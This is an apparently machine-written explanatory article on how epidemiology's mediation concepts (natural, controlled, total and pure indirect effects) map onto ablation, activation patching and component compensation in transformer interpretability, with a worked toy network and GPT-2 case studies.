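# Direct, Indirect and Total Effects of Neural Network Components When Other Components Compensate

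## Interventions, direct effects and indirect effects

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of a trained neural network produce its outputs. Much of its evidence comes from interventions. A researcher replaces the output of one part while the network runs, lets the computation continue, and compares the result with a normal run. A large difference counts as evidence that the part matters for the task. This difference is hard to interpret because later parts take the altered output as part of their input, so their outputs change too. Those changes can add to the effect of the intervention or cancel much of it.

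Epidemiologists had the same difficulty. A drug acts on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches, for which patients take aspirin, and the aspirin may affect the disease too. The question "How much does the drug do?" therefore has several meanings, and since the 1980s statisticians have worked out a separate definition for each. These definitions apply to neural networks almost unchanged.

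### Components and the residual stream

Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector called its embedding. A stack of layers then processes these vectors. Each layer has several attention heads, which copy information from one token position to another, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the vector at the last position into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token.

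The layers do not form a simple chain in which each one overwrites the work of the one before. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the architecture as a set of parts around a shared running vector, the residual stream. Every head and every MLP takes a linear projection of the stream as its input and adds its own output back in. At any depth the stream is therefore the embedding plus everything that earlier parts have added. Writing r₀ for the embedding and attn and mlp for the outputs of each layer, the stream after the last layer L is

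r_L = r₀ + (attn₁ + mlp₁) + (attn₂ + mlp₂) + … + (attn_L + mlp_L).

A component is a part of the network whose output a researcher can replace on its own. Each attention head is a component because the heads within a layer run in parallel and add their outputs separately. An MLP layer, a single neuron or a learned feature can also be a component.

Removing one component usually changes other terms in this sum too, so the total change usually differs from that component's own contribution. For example, a change in layer 3 alters the stream after layer 4, and the output of layer 5 is a nonlinear function of that stream. Other heads in the same layer as the altered one are unaffected because their input is the same as before, but everything computed afterwards from the altered stream can change.

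Because the stream is a sum, whatever earlier layers have written stays in it and reaches later layers whether or not a given component uses it. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) calls this path around a component its bypass. For an attention head, the bypass also includes the other heads in its layer.

### Ablation and activation patching

An ablation replaces a component's output with a value that carries no information about the current input. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of reference inputs. For example, *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) used averages over 20,000 samples, taken separately for each token position. Resample ablation uses the component's output on another input, drawn at random.

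Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that an activation of zero has no special meaning inside a network. Later components normally receive the removed component's average contribution as part of their input, and without it their inputs may fall outside the usual range. Performance can then drop even if the removed component had no part in the task. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) gives this as the reason the field regards zero ablation as the more aggressive method. In its experiments, which fit this explanation, a cut-down model had to keep more of its components to perform well under zero ablation.

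Activation patching replaces a component's output with the value that the same component takes on a second input, which the researcher picks to differ from the first in one respect. Heimersheim and Nanda pair the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a language model completes with "Rome", with "The Louvre is in", for which the answer is "Paris". The experiment takes three forward passes, or runs of the network from input to output (*PatchLens*, 2026). The first two passes run each prompt unchanged. In the third, the researcher runs one of the prompts again, overwrites a single component's output with the value saved from the other prompt, and lets all later components recompute. The usual outcome measure is the logit difference, here the score for "Rome" minus the score for "Paris". Repeating the third pass for each component shows where the network processes the difference between the prompts.

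Patching between two prompts that name different landmarks only identifies components that respond to that difference. A component that detects that the text is in English gives the same output for both prompts, so swapping its output changes nothing. To find it, one would instead patch from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt. Ablation is less selective because it removes everything a component contributes, whatever aspect of the input the component responds to.

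Patching can be done in two directions, noising and denoising. The clean prompt is the one that produces the behaviour of interest, and the corrupted prompt is an altered version of it. Noising puts a corrupted value into the clean run to find patches that break the behaviour. Denoising puts a clean value into the corrupted run to find patches that restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda describe noising as a test of whether the component's clean output is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient to restore it. They stress that the two directions are not symmetric. The terms of mediation analysis can describe exactly how they differ.

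### Total, direct and indirect effects

Call the variable that someone changes the exposure, and the variable through which part of the change travels the mediator. Let a be the changed value of the exposure and a' its baseline value. M(a') is the value that the mediator takes under a'. The central piece of notation is

Y(a, M(a')),

the outcome when the exposure is a but the mediator has the value it would have taken under a'. When exposure and mediator match, the notation shortens: Y(a, M(a)) is just Y(a). Some statistical papers swap the letters and use a for the baseline, so formulas need checking before anyone copies them across.

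Pearl (2001) explains the different effects in *Direct and Indirect Effects* using an example with a drug and aspirin. The exposure is the drug (a for treated, a' for untreated), the mediator is how much aspirin the patient takes, and the outcome is recovery.

| Effect | Formula | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | Y(a) − Y(a') | Drug against no drug, with patients taking aspirin as they please |
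| Controlled direct effect | Y(a, m) − Y(a', m) | Drug against no drug, with every patient on the same aspirin dose m |
| Natural direct effect | Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a') | Drug against no drug, with each patient on the dose he or she would take untreated |
| Total indirect effect | Y(a) − Y(a, M(a')) | Among treated patients, the aspirin they take when treated against the aspirin they would take untreated |
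| Pure indirect effect | Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a') | Among untreated patients, the same two amounts of aspirin |

For a population, each formula becomes an average over its members.

These quantities serve different decisions. A health authority needs the total effect to predict what the drug will do under existing habits. Doctors deciding whether to encourage or discourage aspirin during treatment need the controlled direct effect at several aspirin doses. A manufacturer considering reformulating the drug so that it no longer causes headaches needs the natural direct effect, which shows whether the drug would still work if patients took only the aspirin they would take without the drug. There is no controlled indirect effect, because fixing the aspirin dose blocks the route through aspirin, but no variable can be fixed to block the drug's own action and leave the aspirin route open.

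Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only if given a drug, and for whom the drug works only in combination with aspirin. We also assume that aspirin alone does nothing for this patient, and we score recovery as 1. For comparison, we invent a second patient who has the same aspirin habit but recovers if given either the drug or aspirin.

| Effect | Drug works only with aspirin | Either substance is enough |
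|---|---|---|
| Total effect | 1 | 1 |
| Controlled direct effect, no aspirin | 0 | 1 |
| Controlled direct effect, with aspirin | 1 | 0 |
| Natural direct effect | 0 | 1 |
| Total indirect effect | 1 | 0 |
| Pure indirect effect | 0 | 1 |

Both patients recover if treated and not otherwise, but they differ in how recovery depends on aspirin. All of the first patient's recovery runs through aspirin if we measure by taking aspirin away from the treated patient (the total indirect effect), and none of it does if we measure by giving aspirin to the untreated patient (the pure indirect effect). Both answers are equally justified, and they are reversed for the second patient. The total indirect effect minus the pure indirect effect is the interaction, the part of an effect that depends on the state of everything else. It is 1 for the first patient and −1 for the second.

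The natural direct effect and the total indirect effect always sum to the total effect, because Y(a, M(a')) cancels out. The natural direct effect and the pure indirect effect do not always sum to it. For the first patient, both are zero and the total effect is 1. The pure indirect effect does give the total effect when added to the total direct effect, Y(a) − Y(a', M(a)), which compares drug with no drug while holding aspirin at the amount the patient takes when treated.

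Patching fits this scheme when a is the clean prompt, a' is the corrupted prompt and the mediator is one component. Noising measures the total indirect effect, Y(a) − Y(a, M(a')). Denoising measures the pure indirect effect, Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a'). The two patients correspond to the AND and OR gates that Heimersheim and Nanda use to explain why the two directions disagree. If a later component needs both of its inputs (AND), noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one restores nothing. If either input suffices (OR), denoising one restores the behaviour, but noising one has no visible effect because the other is still clean.

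### How one name came to mean two things

The definitions predate their use in interpretability, and their history explains some confusing labels. According to Richardson and Rotnitzky (2014), in *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*, epidemiologists discussed direct and indirect effects of exposures that vary over time only informally until 1986, when Robins defined the contrast now called the controlled direct effect. Social scientists had long worked with direct effects in linear models, but the controlled and natural versions are equal in those models, so nobody had needed to separate them.

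The other definitions in the table go back to Robins and Greenland's *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (1992). Richardson and Rotnitzky illustrate the problem with a trial in which a programme to stop smoking reduces both high blood pressure and heart attacks, and the question is what fraction of the reduction in heart attacks does not come through lower blood pressure. A controlled direct effect gives no single answer, because there is one such effect for every level at which an experimenter might fix the mediator, here blood pressure. Robins and Greenland instead held the mediator at the value each person would have had without the exposure, and called the resulting effect the "pure" direct effect. They called the rest of the total effect the "total" indirect effect.

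Pearl adopted the pure direct effect in 2001 and renamed it the natural direct effect. He also defined a natural indirect effect, Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a'), which keeps the exposure at its baseline and changes only the mediator. This was earlier called the pure indirect effect. Later authors, including the epidemiologist VanderWeele in 2013, used "natural indirect effect" for the total indirect effect. Vaidvanathan and colleagues explain in a footnote that they follow VanderWeele because noising is the more common experiment in work on transformers. "NIE" can therefore mean the pure indirect effect in one paper and the total indirect effect in another.

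The choice of baseline is a second source of trouble. If a researcher treats the clean prompt as the baseline and the corrupted prompt as the change, Pearl's formula gives Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a), which is the noising result with its sign reversed. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) defines a component's "indirect effect" as the difference between an ordinary run and a run on the same input with the component's value replaced, and credits the idea to Pearl and to Robins and Greenland. When that input is the clean prompt, this is noising, and the credit to Pearl is fair if the clean prompt is also the baseline. Because "indirect effect" can refer to different experiments, readers need the formula to tell which one was run.

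From here on, the corrupted prompt is the baseline whenever the exposure is a change of prompt. The "total indirect effect" is the effect measured by noising one component, and the "pure indirect effect" (PIE) is the effect measured by denoising one component. The term "natural indirect effect" appears only where a paper used it for its own result.

### Why natural effects are hard to measure in people

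Some statisticians distrust natural effects because ordinary experiments on people do not reveal them. In a trial that randomizes the drug, researchers observe Y(a) and M(a) for treated patients, and Y(a') and M(a') for untreated ones. If they randomize both drug and aspirin, they can estimate the average of Y(a, m) for each dose m, which is enough for controlled direct effects. Neither trial gives them Y(a, M(a')), the outcome for a treated person who takes exactly as much aspirin as they would have taken untreated, because that dose can be observed only by leaving the person untreated. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, call such a quantity a cross-world counterfactual, since it combines two histories of one person that cannot both happen.

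Robins and Greenland showed that direct and indirect effects cannot be separated without special assumptions, even in a randomized crossover trial of the exposure, where each person receives both treatments in turn. Such a trial can reveal both M(a) and M(a'), but no run combines treatment with the dose that occurs without treatment.

Pearl's way out is an assumption. Suppose that how a patient would respond to the drug at a given aspirin dose is statistically independent of how much aspirin the same patient would take untreated, and that there is no confounding of the usual kind. Then the natural direct effect equals

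Σₘ [E(Y | a, m) − E(Y | a', m)] · P(m | a'),

where E(Y | a, m) is the average outcome among people with exposure a and dose m. This is a weighted average of controlled direct effects, and the weights are how common each dose is among untreated patients. The independence it relies on is a relation between two worlds, and Richardson and Rotnitzky note that no randomized experiment could observe both sides of it, even in principle. Critics therefore object that the formula gives up the principle that causal claims should be reducible to possible experiments.

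The assumption can also fail in ordinary ways. Robins and colleagues imagine a trial of ivermectin against river blindness in a region where shops already sell the drug. Ivermectin damages some patients' eyesight by provoking an immune reaction, so the organizers give trial participants access to a clinic that treats the reaction. People outside the trial have no clinic and decide for themselves whether to buy the drug. The natural direct effect here is the effect the clinic would have on eyesight if people chose ivermectin as they do outside the trial. People who would buy ivermectin on their own are also more likely to accept the clinic's treatment, but the trial assigned the drug at random, so its records can't be used to identify them. We can therefore estimate the clinic's effect when everyone takes ivermectin and when no one does, but not the natural direct effect.

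A neural network has none of these problems. The researcher runs the corrupted prompt and saves M(a'), then runs the clean prompt and inserts the saved value. The output is Y(a, M(a')) for that pair of prompts. The earlier run does not change the network, and repeating a run under the same conditions gives the same activations. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) observe in *The Hydra Effect* that causal analysis of networks is almost the reverse of causal analysis elsewhere. The researcher knows the causal model down to each parameter, can carry out long chains of interventions quickly and can read every variable at once, but the parameters have no labels and it is unclear how to group them into meaningful variables.

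Most of the epidemiological literature on mediation is about the assumptions needed to estimate these effects. That work is unnecessary for a network, where the harder problem is choosing which effect to measure. Pearl's health authority, doctors and manufacturer know what decisions they face, but an interpretability researcher who wants to know whether a head "matters" has usually not yet specified which comparison would answer the question.

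### The component as mediator and the component as exposure

A researcher has to define the exposure before choosing among the effects, and interpretability papers define it in two ways. In the set-up used so far, the exposure is the prompt and the component is the mediator. The researcher wants to know how much of the difference between "Colosseum" and "Louvre" reaches the output through one head. Mueller et al. and Vaidvanathan et al. both frame patching this way.

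McGrath and colleagues use the other set-up, in which the prompt is fixed and the exposure is the component's own output. An ablation changes this output from its ordinary value c to a replacement c'. The mediators are the later components, which produce outputs L(c) after the ordinary value and L(c') after the replacement.

| | Component as mediator | Component as exposure |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The prompt, from a' to a | The component's output, from c to c', on one prompt |
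| What mediates | The component | All later components |
| Total effect | Clean output minus corrupted output | Y(c', L(c')) − Y(c, L(c)): replace the component and let everything later respond |
| Natural direct effect | What reaches the output around the component | Y(c', L(c)) − Y(c, L(c)): replace the component and hold everything later at its original values |

"Direct effect" has nearly opposite meanings in the two columns. With the component as mediator, it covers the influence of the prompt that avoids the component. With the component as exposure, it is the component's own contribution to the final sum in the residual stream. (Freezing some routes and leaving others open gives path-specific effects, which Pearl also defined in 2001.)

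For the exposure set-up, McGrath and colleagues show that the direct effect takes very little computation. Before the unembedding, their model divides the final stream by a measure of its size, σ. If the researcher holds σ at the value from the ordinary run, the logits are a linear function of the components' outputs, and the direct effect on the logits is

(c' − c) · G · W / σ,

where G is a diagonal matrix of learned scaling factors and W is the unembedding matrix. Under zero ablation c' vanishes, and the direct effect is just the component's ordinary output passed through the unembedding, with a minus sign. Only a component at the last token position can have a direct effect on the next token. Anything computed at an earlier position needs a later attention head to carry it across, so its whole effect is indirect.

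Much of the confusion between the set-ups arises because they share an experiment. The experimenter runs the model on the clean prompt, inserts the component's value from a corrupted prompt, lets everything later recompute, and compares outputs. Vaidvanathan and colleagues would report the result as the component's natural indirect effect, which is the total indirect effect in the terms fixed above. McGrath and colleagues would report it as the component's total effect. The two numbers differ only in sign, because one team subtracts the patched output from the clean one and the other does the reverse. Both labels are correct, since one describes the effect of a change of prompt that passes through the component and the other describes the effect of changing the component itself. Neither measure separates what the component wrote to the residual stream from how later components responded when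 that output was replaced.

Zero and mean ablation fit the mediator set-up less well. They hold the component at one value m for every input, as a controlled direct effect requires, but that effect is Y(a, m) − Y(a', m), which compares two prompts with the component ablated in both. Ablation studies usually report Y(a) − Y(a, m), the drop in output on a single prompt. If the component is treated as the exposure, this difference is the total effect of ablating it, with the sign reversed. It is not one of the five effects of the prompt.

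The exposure set-up is the one in which compensation is easiest to define. Subtract the natural direct effect from the total effect, and what remains is

Y(c', L(c')) − Y(c', L(c)),

the part due to later components responding while the component is gone. McGrath and colleagues define their "indirect effect" differently: they put the component back to its ordinary value and set only the later ones to their ablation values, which is the pure version. (As printed, their formula takes those values from the alternative prompt. The counterpart of Pearl's definition would use the values that the later components take on the original prompt once the ablation has happened.) In a nonlinear network the pure version can differ from the remainder, just as it did for the patient who needed both drug and aspirin.

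An indirect effect can offset a direct effect of the opposite sign. Pearl illustrates this with an example from a 1976 note by the philosopher Hesslow. Doctors suspected a contraceptive pill of causing blood clots. Pregnancy also causes clots, and the pill prevents pregnancies, so it has a harmful direct effect and a protective indirect one. The total effect depends on how likely the women in a study were to become pregnant without the pill, and in some groups it could be close to zero even though the direct effect is the same. Ablating an attention head can also have opposing effects. It lowers the right answer's score by the head's direct contribution, but later components then raise the score by some other amount. An experimenter who records only the total effect sees only the difference between these two amounts.

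## A small network with a backup, worked by hand

In a network with one input and two components, we can compute by hand both what an ablated component contributed and how much a later one makes up for. The input x is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt, and

P = 4x

B = max(0, 3x − P)

Y = P + B.

P is the primary component and Y is the output. B is a backup that takes both the input and P's output and contributes only when P falls below 3x. A later section describes attention heads in GPT-2 that behave similarly. On the clean prompt, P is 4, so B is max(0, 3x − P) = max(0, 3 − 4) = 0 and Y is 4. On the corrupted prompt, everything is 0, so the total effect of the prompt is 4.

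### Ablating and patching the two components

| Run | P | B | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean, P set to 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Clean, P set to 0, B frozen at its clean value | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted, P set to 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Clean, B set to 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Clean, P and B both set to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ablating P on the clean run lowers the output by only 1, because B rises to max(0, 3 − 0) = 3. If the experimenter freezes B at its clean value of 0, the same ablation lowers the output by 4. With P as the exposure, the total effect of the ablation is −1 and the natural direct effect is −4. The difference of 3 is the compensation.

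P is 0 on the corrupted prompt, so setting it to 0 on the clean run is also noising. The total indirect effect of the prompt through P is therefore 1. For denoising, the experimenter runs the corrupted prompt and sets P to 4. B is then max(0, 0 − 4) = 0, the output is 4, and the pure indirect effect is 4. The interaction is 1 − 4 = −3. Vaidvanathan and colleagues compute the same quantity from four runs,

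Y(a) − Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a') = 4 − 4 − 3 + 0 = −3.

It is negative because the clean input also reaches B. Without P, the clean run still outputs 3, while the corrupted run outputs 0. P therefore accounts for a quarter of the prompt's effect when measured by noising and all of it when measured by denoising.

*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that this kind of disagreement can arise in a simplified one-block model. In that model, the effect of patching a component on the decision is independent of the other components, but the effect of ablating it depends on whether they protect the output. In a network trained to test the theory, patching a single site moved the decision further than was needed to flip the answer, yet ablating that site's weights left most answers correct. A researcher who ran only the ablation would think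 the site dispensable, despite its surprisingly large effect under patching.

Ablating B alone does not change the output, since B is already 0. Patching B between the two prompts has no effect in either direction, because B is 0 on both. B therefore differs from an input to an OR gate, where both inputs are active on the clean prompt and denoising either one restores the output. B's effect appears only when the experimenter also intervenes on P. Ablating both components lowers the output by 4, while the separate reductions of 1 for P and 0 for B add up to only 1.

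The table rows for freezing B at its clean value and ablating B give the same result only because B's clean value is 0. If B had contributed 1 on the clean prompt, freezing it would have kept that 1 and ablating it would have removed it.

### The order of the steps

The contributions of P and B simply add up at the output, which makes the compensation easy to define. Outputs in real networks are often not additive. A probability cannot exceed 1, for instance, and the final normalization in a transformer divides every contribution by a number that depends on all of them. The simplest way to put this into the example is a cap:

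Y = min(P + B, 4).

No run in the table above has P + B greater than 4, so the cap doesn't change any of the results. It matters only when P is 4 and B is 3.

| | B = 0 | B = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| P = 4 | 4 | 4 |
| P = 0 | 0 | 3 |

The controlled direct effect of raising P from 0 to 4 is now 4 when B is held at 0 and 1 when B is held at 3.

Ablating P moves the network from the top left cell to the bottom right cell, changing the output by −1. How this change is split between P and B depends on which one changes first. If P changes first, the output falls from 4 to 0, then rises to 3 when B changes, giving −4 for P and +3 for B. If B changes first, the output stays at 4, then falls to 3 when P changes, giving −1 for P and 0 for B. Without the cap, the top right cell would be 7, and both orders would give −4 for P and +3 for B.

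Pearl proved more generally that the total effect of a change equals its natural indirect effect minus the natural direct effect of the reverse change. Here the indirect effect is 0, and the reverse change puts P back while B stays at 3, which raises the output by 1, so the total effect is 0 − 1 = −1. Measuring both effects from the intact network instead gives a direct effect of −4 and an indirect effect of 0, which do not add up to −1.

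That second calculation uses the definitions of McGrath and colleagues, who measure the pure indirect effect. In the capped network it would suggest that B does not compensate at all, even though B supplies the whole remaining output of 3. The split that changes P first is more useful for studying self-repair because it includes the run with P removed and B frozen, which shows how much the ablation would have reduced the output if B had not responded.

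Another option is to report the interaction separately. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* sets out a four-part decomposition due to VanderWeele, which requires a reference value m* for the mediator. For the ablation of P in the capped network, it gives:

| Part | m* = 0 | m* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct effect at m* | −4 | −1 |
| Reference interaction | 0 | −3 |
| Mediated interaction | 3 | 3 |
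| Pure indirect effect | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | −1 | −1 |

The reference interaction is the change in P's direct effect when B moves from m* to its ordinary value. The mediated interaction is the further change when B moves from its ordinary value to its value after the ablation. The first two rows always sum to the natural direct effect, here −4. This decomposition does not depend on an order, but the researcher still has to choose m*, which affects the first two parts.

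The number of choices grows quickly with the number of components. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* covers two mediators, the first of which affects the second. The effect through the first mediator alone has eight versions, because each of three other inputs in the formula can take its baseline or its changed value. If a researcher measures each path with all the others at baseline, the results may not sum to the total effect. A language model has far more than ten routes, and even ten can be switched in 3,628,800 different orders.

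Researchers can also train a network to avoid the problem. Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, built networks in which each of the last components stands for a concept people can name, such as "left turn" for a driving model. One term of the training loss penalizes any gap between the effect of switching on all the concepts together and the sum of their effects when each is switched on alone. When this gap is zero, the concepts' separate contributions account for the whole output. Ordinary language models have no such training objective, so researchers have to measure the interaction or choose an order.

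### Natural and controlled effects across prompts

On a single prompt, a natural direct effect always equals one of the controlled direct effects. On the clean prompt, B is ordinarily 0, so the natural direct effect of ablating P is Y(P = 0, B = 0) − Y(P = 4, B = 0). This is also the controlled direct effect with B held at 0, so the reference interaction is zero in the first column of the table above.

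The two can differ once there are several prompts. Suppose a second clean prompt contains an extra cue that raises B to 3 whatever P does. Because of the cap, the output on this prompt is also 4. Ablating P lowers the output by 1 on both clean prompts. On the first, B compensates by rising from 0 to 3. On the second, B is already 3, and P added only 1 to the output because of the cap.

| Cost of ablating P | First prompt | Second prompt | Average |
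|---|---|---|---|
| B free to respond | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B held at each prompt's own clean value | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| B held at 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B held at 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B held at its average, 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The second row is the natural direct effect, and the last three are controlled direct effects. Holding B at its average gives the right average here only because the effect of the ablation changes linearly as B goes from 0 to 3. It still gives the wrong value for each individual prompt. A paper that reports an ablation "with everything else frozen" therefore needs to specify whether the frozen values come from each prompt or are the same for all of them.

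Fixing a component at one value for every prompt can also make the component seem to carry information that it does not. In the capped network without intervention, B is 0 on both the original clean and corrupted prompts, so none of the prompt's effect passes through it. Holding B at 3 on both prompts gives outputs of 4 and 3, so the difference between the outputs shrinks from 4 to 1. This could be misread as showing that three quarters of the prompt's effect passes through B.

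Miles (2022), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, calls this quantity, the total effect minus a controlled direct effect, the "portion eliminated". It can be nonzero because the mediator carries part of the effect or because the mediator and the exposure interact, and we can't distinguish the two from the number alone. The number is still useful in practice because it measures how much of the effect would disappear if someone fixed the mediator at the value used in the controlled direct effect.

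### Drawing the replacement at random

Mean ablation over the two original prompts sets P to 2. On the clean prompt, B is then 1 and the output is 3, a drop of 1, as with zero ablation. Any value of P from 0 to 3 gives the same output, because B makes up the difference to 3. The mean depends on which inputs are averaged. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses only corrupted inputs, which would set P to 0 here.

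Resample ablation draws P at random instead. If 0 and 4 are equally likely, the output on the clean prompt is 3 or 4, an average drop of 0.5. Averaging P before the run gives a different result from averaging the outputs afterwards because B is nonlinear. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* makes the same distinction for studies of people. A deterministic intervention sets the mediator to one value, while a stochastic intervention draws it from a distribution. Stochastic interventions need enough draws. McGrath and colleagues took replacements from 15 other prompts and found that the effect varied substantially between replacements.

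On the corrupted prompt, ablating P can raise the output. Mean ablation raises it from 0 to 2, and resample ablation with a draw of 4 raises it to 4, as if the input had been clean. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* calls this kind of error "spoofing", because later components receive false information about the input. An ablation is supposed to measure deletion, which is the loss of true information. The paper proposes optimal ablation, which replaces the component with the constant that does the least damage on average. In the example that constant is 0, and the average absolute change in output over the two prompts is 0.5, compared with 1.5 for mean ablation and 1.25 for resample ablation. None of these replacements depends on x, so they all delete the same information, and the excess over 0.5 is due to spoofing.

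This excess was large in an experiment on GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model from OpenAI. The prompts were sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with "John". For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resample ablation. Most of the importance that the standard methods assigned to a typical component therefore came from replacement values that gave the rest of the model wrong information.

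However, optimal ablation does not remove the backup's effect. Ablating P on the clean prompt still has an effect of only 1, because the method measures how well the model can do without P, including B's compensation. To measure what P contributes in the intact network, a researcher has to freeze B.

Epidemiologists also use random replacements, but for a different reason: to avoid cross-world counterfactuals. In place of the value that a treated patient's mediator would have taken without treatment, they use a random draw from the values of untreated patients. The randomized interventional indirect effect is

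E[Y(a, G(a))] − E[Y(a, G(a'))],

where G(a) is a random draw from the mediator's distribution under exposure a, usually among people with the same background characteristics. As *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* explains, such a draw matches only the mediator's distribution, not each individual's own value.

Miles shows that an interventional indirect effect can be nonzero even if the exposure affects nobody's outcome through the mediator. In his counterexample, the exposure changes the mediator in some people and the mediator changes the outcome in others, but no one belongs to both groups. The same can happen with prompts. Suppose a data set contains two equally common kinds of prompt pair:

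| | Head's output, clean | Head's output, corrupted | Later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First kind | 1 | 0 | Ignore the head |
| Second kind | 0 | 0 | Copy the head's output into Y |

The head does not transmit the prompt's effect on any pair, and Y is 0 throughout if nothing else contributes to it. To compute the interventional indirect effect, we replace the head's output on each clean prompt with a random draw from its outputs on all clean prompts. The draw is 1 half the time, and half the prompts are of the second kind, so Y averages 1/4. Draws from the corrupted prompts are always 0. The interventional indirect effect is 1/4, the limit that Miles's counterexample can approach. Interventional direct and indirect effects add up to a total that compares one set of random draws with another. That total is also 1/4 here, while the real total effect is 0.

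Miles quotes VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen, who expected such cases only in extremely unusual settings. Whether or not that holds for patients, pooling different kinds of text can easily create such a case. Resample ablation has the same weakness, although it compares a random draw with the head's own value rather than with another draw. Drawing replacements only from prompts of the same kind solves the problem in this example. A researcher can also take each replacement from the prompt's own corrupted partner, which gives the natural effect itself.

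### From procedure to estimand

Two more procedures belong in the comparison. Direct logit attribution is the usual name for passing a component's ordinary output through the unembedding, the shortcut to the direct effect described earlier. In the example it is just P's term in the sum, 4. Path patching changes a component along chosen routes only. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, explain it by writing the component once for each route. For the uncapped network this gives

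Y = P₁ + max(0, 3x − P₂),

where P₁ is the copy that goes straight to the output and P₂ the copy that goes to B. Setting only P₁ to 0 on the clean run lowers the output from 4 to 0. Setting only P₂ to 0 raises it to 7, or leaves it at 4 if there is a cap.

The next table lists what each procedure estimates (its estimand) and the lost or restored output it gives for P. Unless stated otherwise, the results apply to the original pair of prompts, with or without the cap.

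| Procedure | Estimand | Result for P | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | Natural direct effect of zeroing the component, sign reversed | 4 | Contributions add at the output; zero is the right comparison |
| Path patching to the output | Natural direct effect of swapping in the component's value from the other prompt, sign reversed | 4 | The prompts differ in the relevant respect; other components can stay at their original values |
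| Noising | Total indirect effect of the prompt | 1 | The prompts differ in the relevant respect; later responses count as part of the effect |
| Denoising | Pure indirect effect of the prompt | 4 | The prompts differ in the relevant respect; the corrupted run is a suitable background |
| Zero or mean ablation | Total effect of fixing the component at a constant, sign reversed | 1 | The constant represents absence and does not mislead later components |
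| Resample ablation | Average total effect of random replacements, sign reversed | 0.5 | The pool of inputs is suitable and the number of draws large enough |
| Ablation, others fixed at each prompt's own values | Natural direct effect of the ablation, sign reversed | 4 | The frozen values still make sense once the component is gone |
| Ablation, others fixed at one value for all prompts | Controlled direct effect, sign reversed | 4 with B at 0; 1 with B at 3 and the cap | The chosen value is relevant to the question |

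Some of the methods in the table agree only because of the numbers chosen for this example. Path patching matches direct logit attribution because P is 0 on the corrupted prompt. If P were 1 there, path patching would give 3 and direct logit attribution would still give 4. Zero ablation matches noising for the same reason. Mean ablation also gives the same result as noising, but Vaidvanathan and colleagues point out that it defines neither a pure indirect effect nor an interaction, because it inserts a value that no input produces (here, 2).

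Direct logit attribution also assumes that the components' contributions add up to the output. On the prompt with the extra cue, it assigns 4 to P and 3 to B, but the output is capped at 4. In a transformer, freezing the final normalization factor prevents this mismatch, because the contributions then sum to the actual logits. But removing a component changes that factor, so the component's attribution does not exactly match the effect of removing it, even if no later component responds.

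In practice, the choice of effect can matter more than the choice of replacement value. *Successor Heads* (2023) studies attention heads that move to the next item in a sequence, for example from "Monday" to "Tuesday". It reports that this behaviour makes up 27% of one head's work when measured by total effect with mean ablation, and 30% with resample ablation. The share is 6.5% when measured by indirect effect with mean ablation.

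## Gender bias and factual recall in GPT-2

Two studies of GPT-2 introduced mediation analysis to research on language models. Both treat a component as the mediator of a change in the input. The first, on gender bias, found that direct and indirect effects nearly add up to the total effect, which made compensation easy to overlook. The second, on factual recall, included a test that holds later components fixed. Its conclusions started a dispute about whether engineers can tell where to change a fact from where it is found in the network.

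### From "nurse" to "man"

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, measured how gender stereotypes pass through GPT-2. In their example, the model reads "The nurse said that" and gives "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1% as the next word. They divide the probability of the anti-stereotypical word by that of the stereotypical one, which gives 0.14 here. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises the ratio to 13.1. They report effects as proportional changes, so the total effect is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

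The experiments on attention heads used longer sentences, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". This prompt can continue with "was caring", which fits the nurse, or "was screaming", which fits the farmer. The intervention changes "she" to "he".

For each neuron or head, they then measured Pearl's natural direct and indirect effects, with the original prompt as the baseline. Neither prompt is corrupted, so whether the run for the indirect effect is noising or denoising depends on which prompt is treated as clean. For heads, the researchers replaced only the attention weights, which set how much a head reads from each word.

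In GPT-2 small, the total effect was 112.3 on the profession prompts and 0.25 on Winobias, the main set of pronoun sentences. The same network with random weights gave 0.12 and 0.07, so the bias comes from training. Changing 10 of the 144 attention heads had as much effect as changing all of them, and changing 4% of the neurons had as much effect as changing all the neurons.

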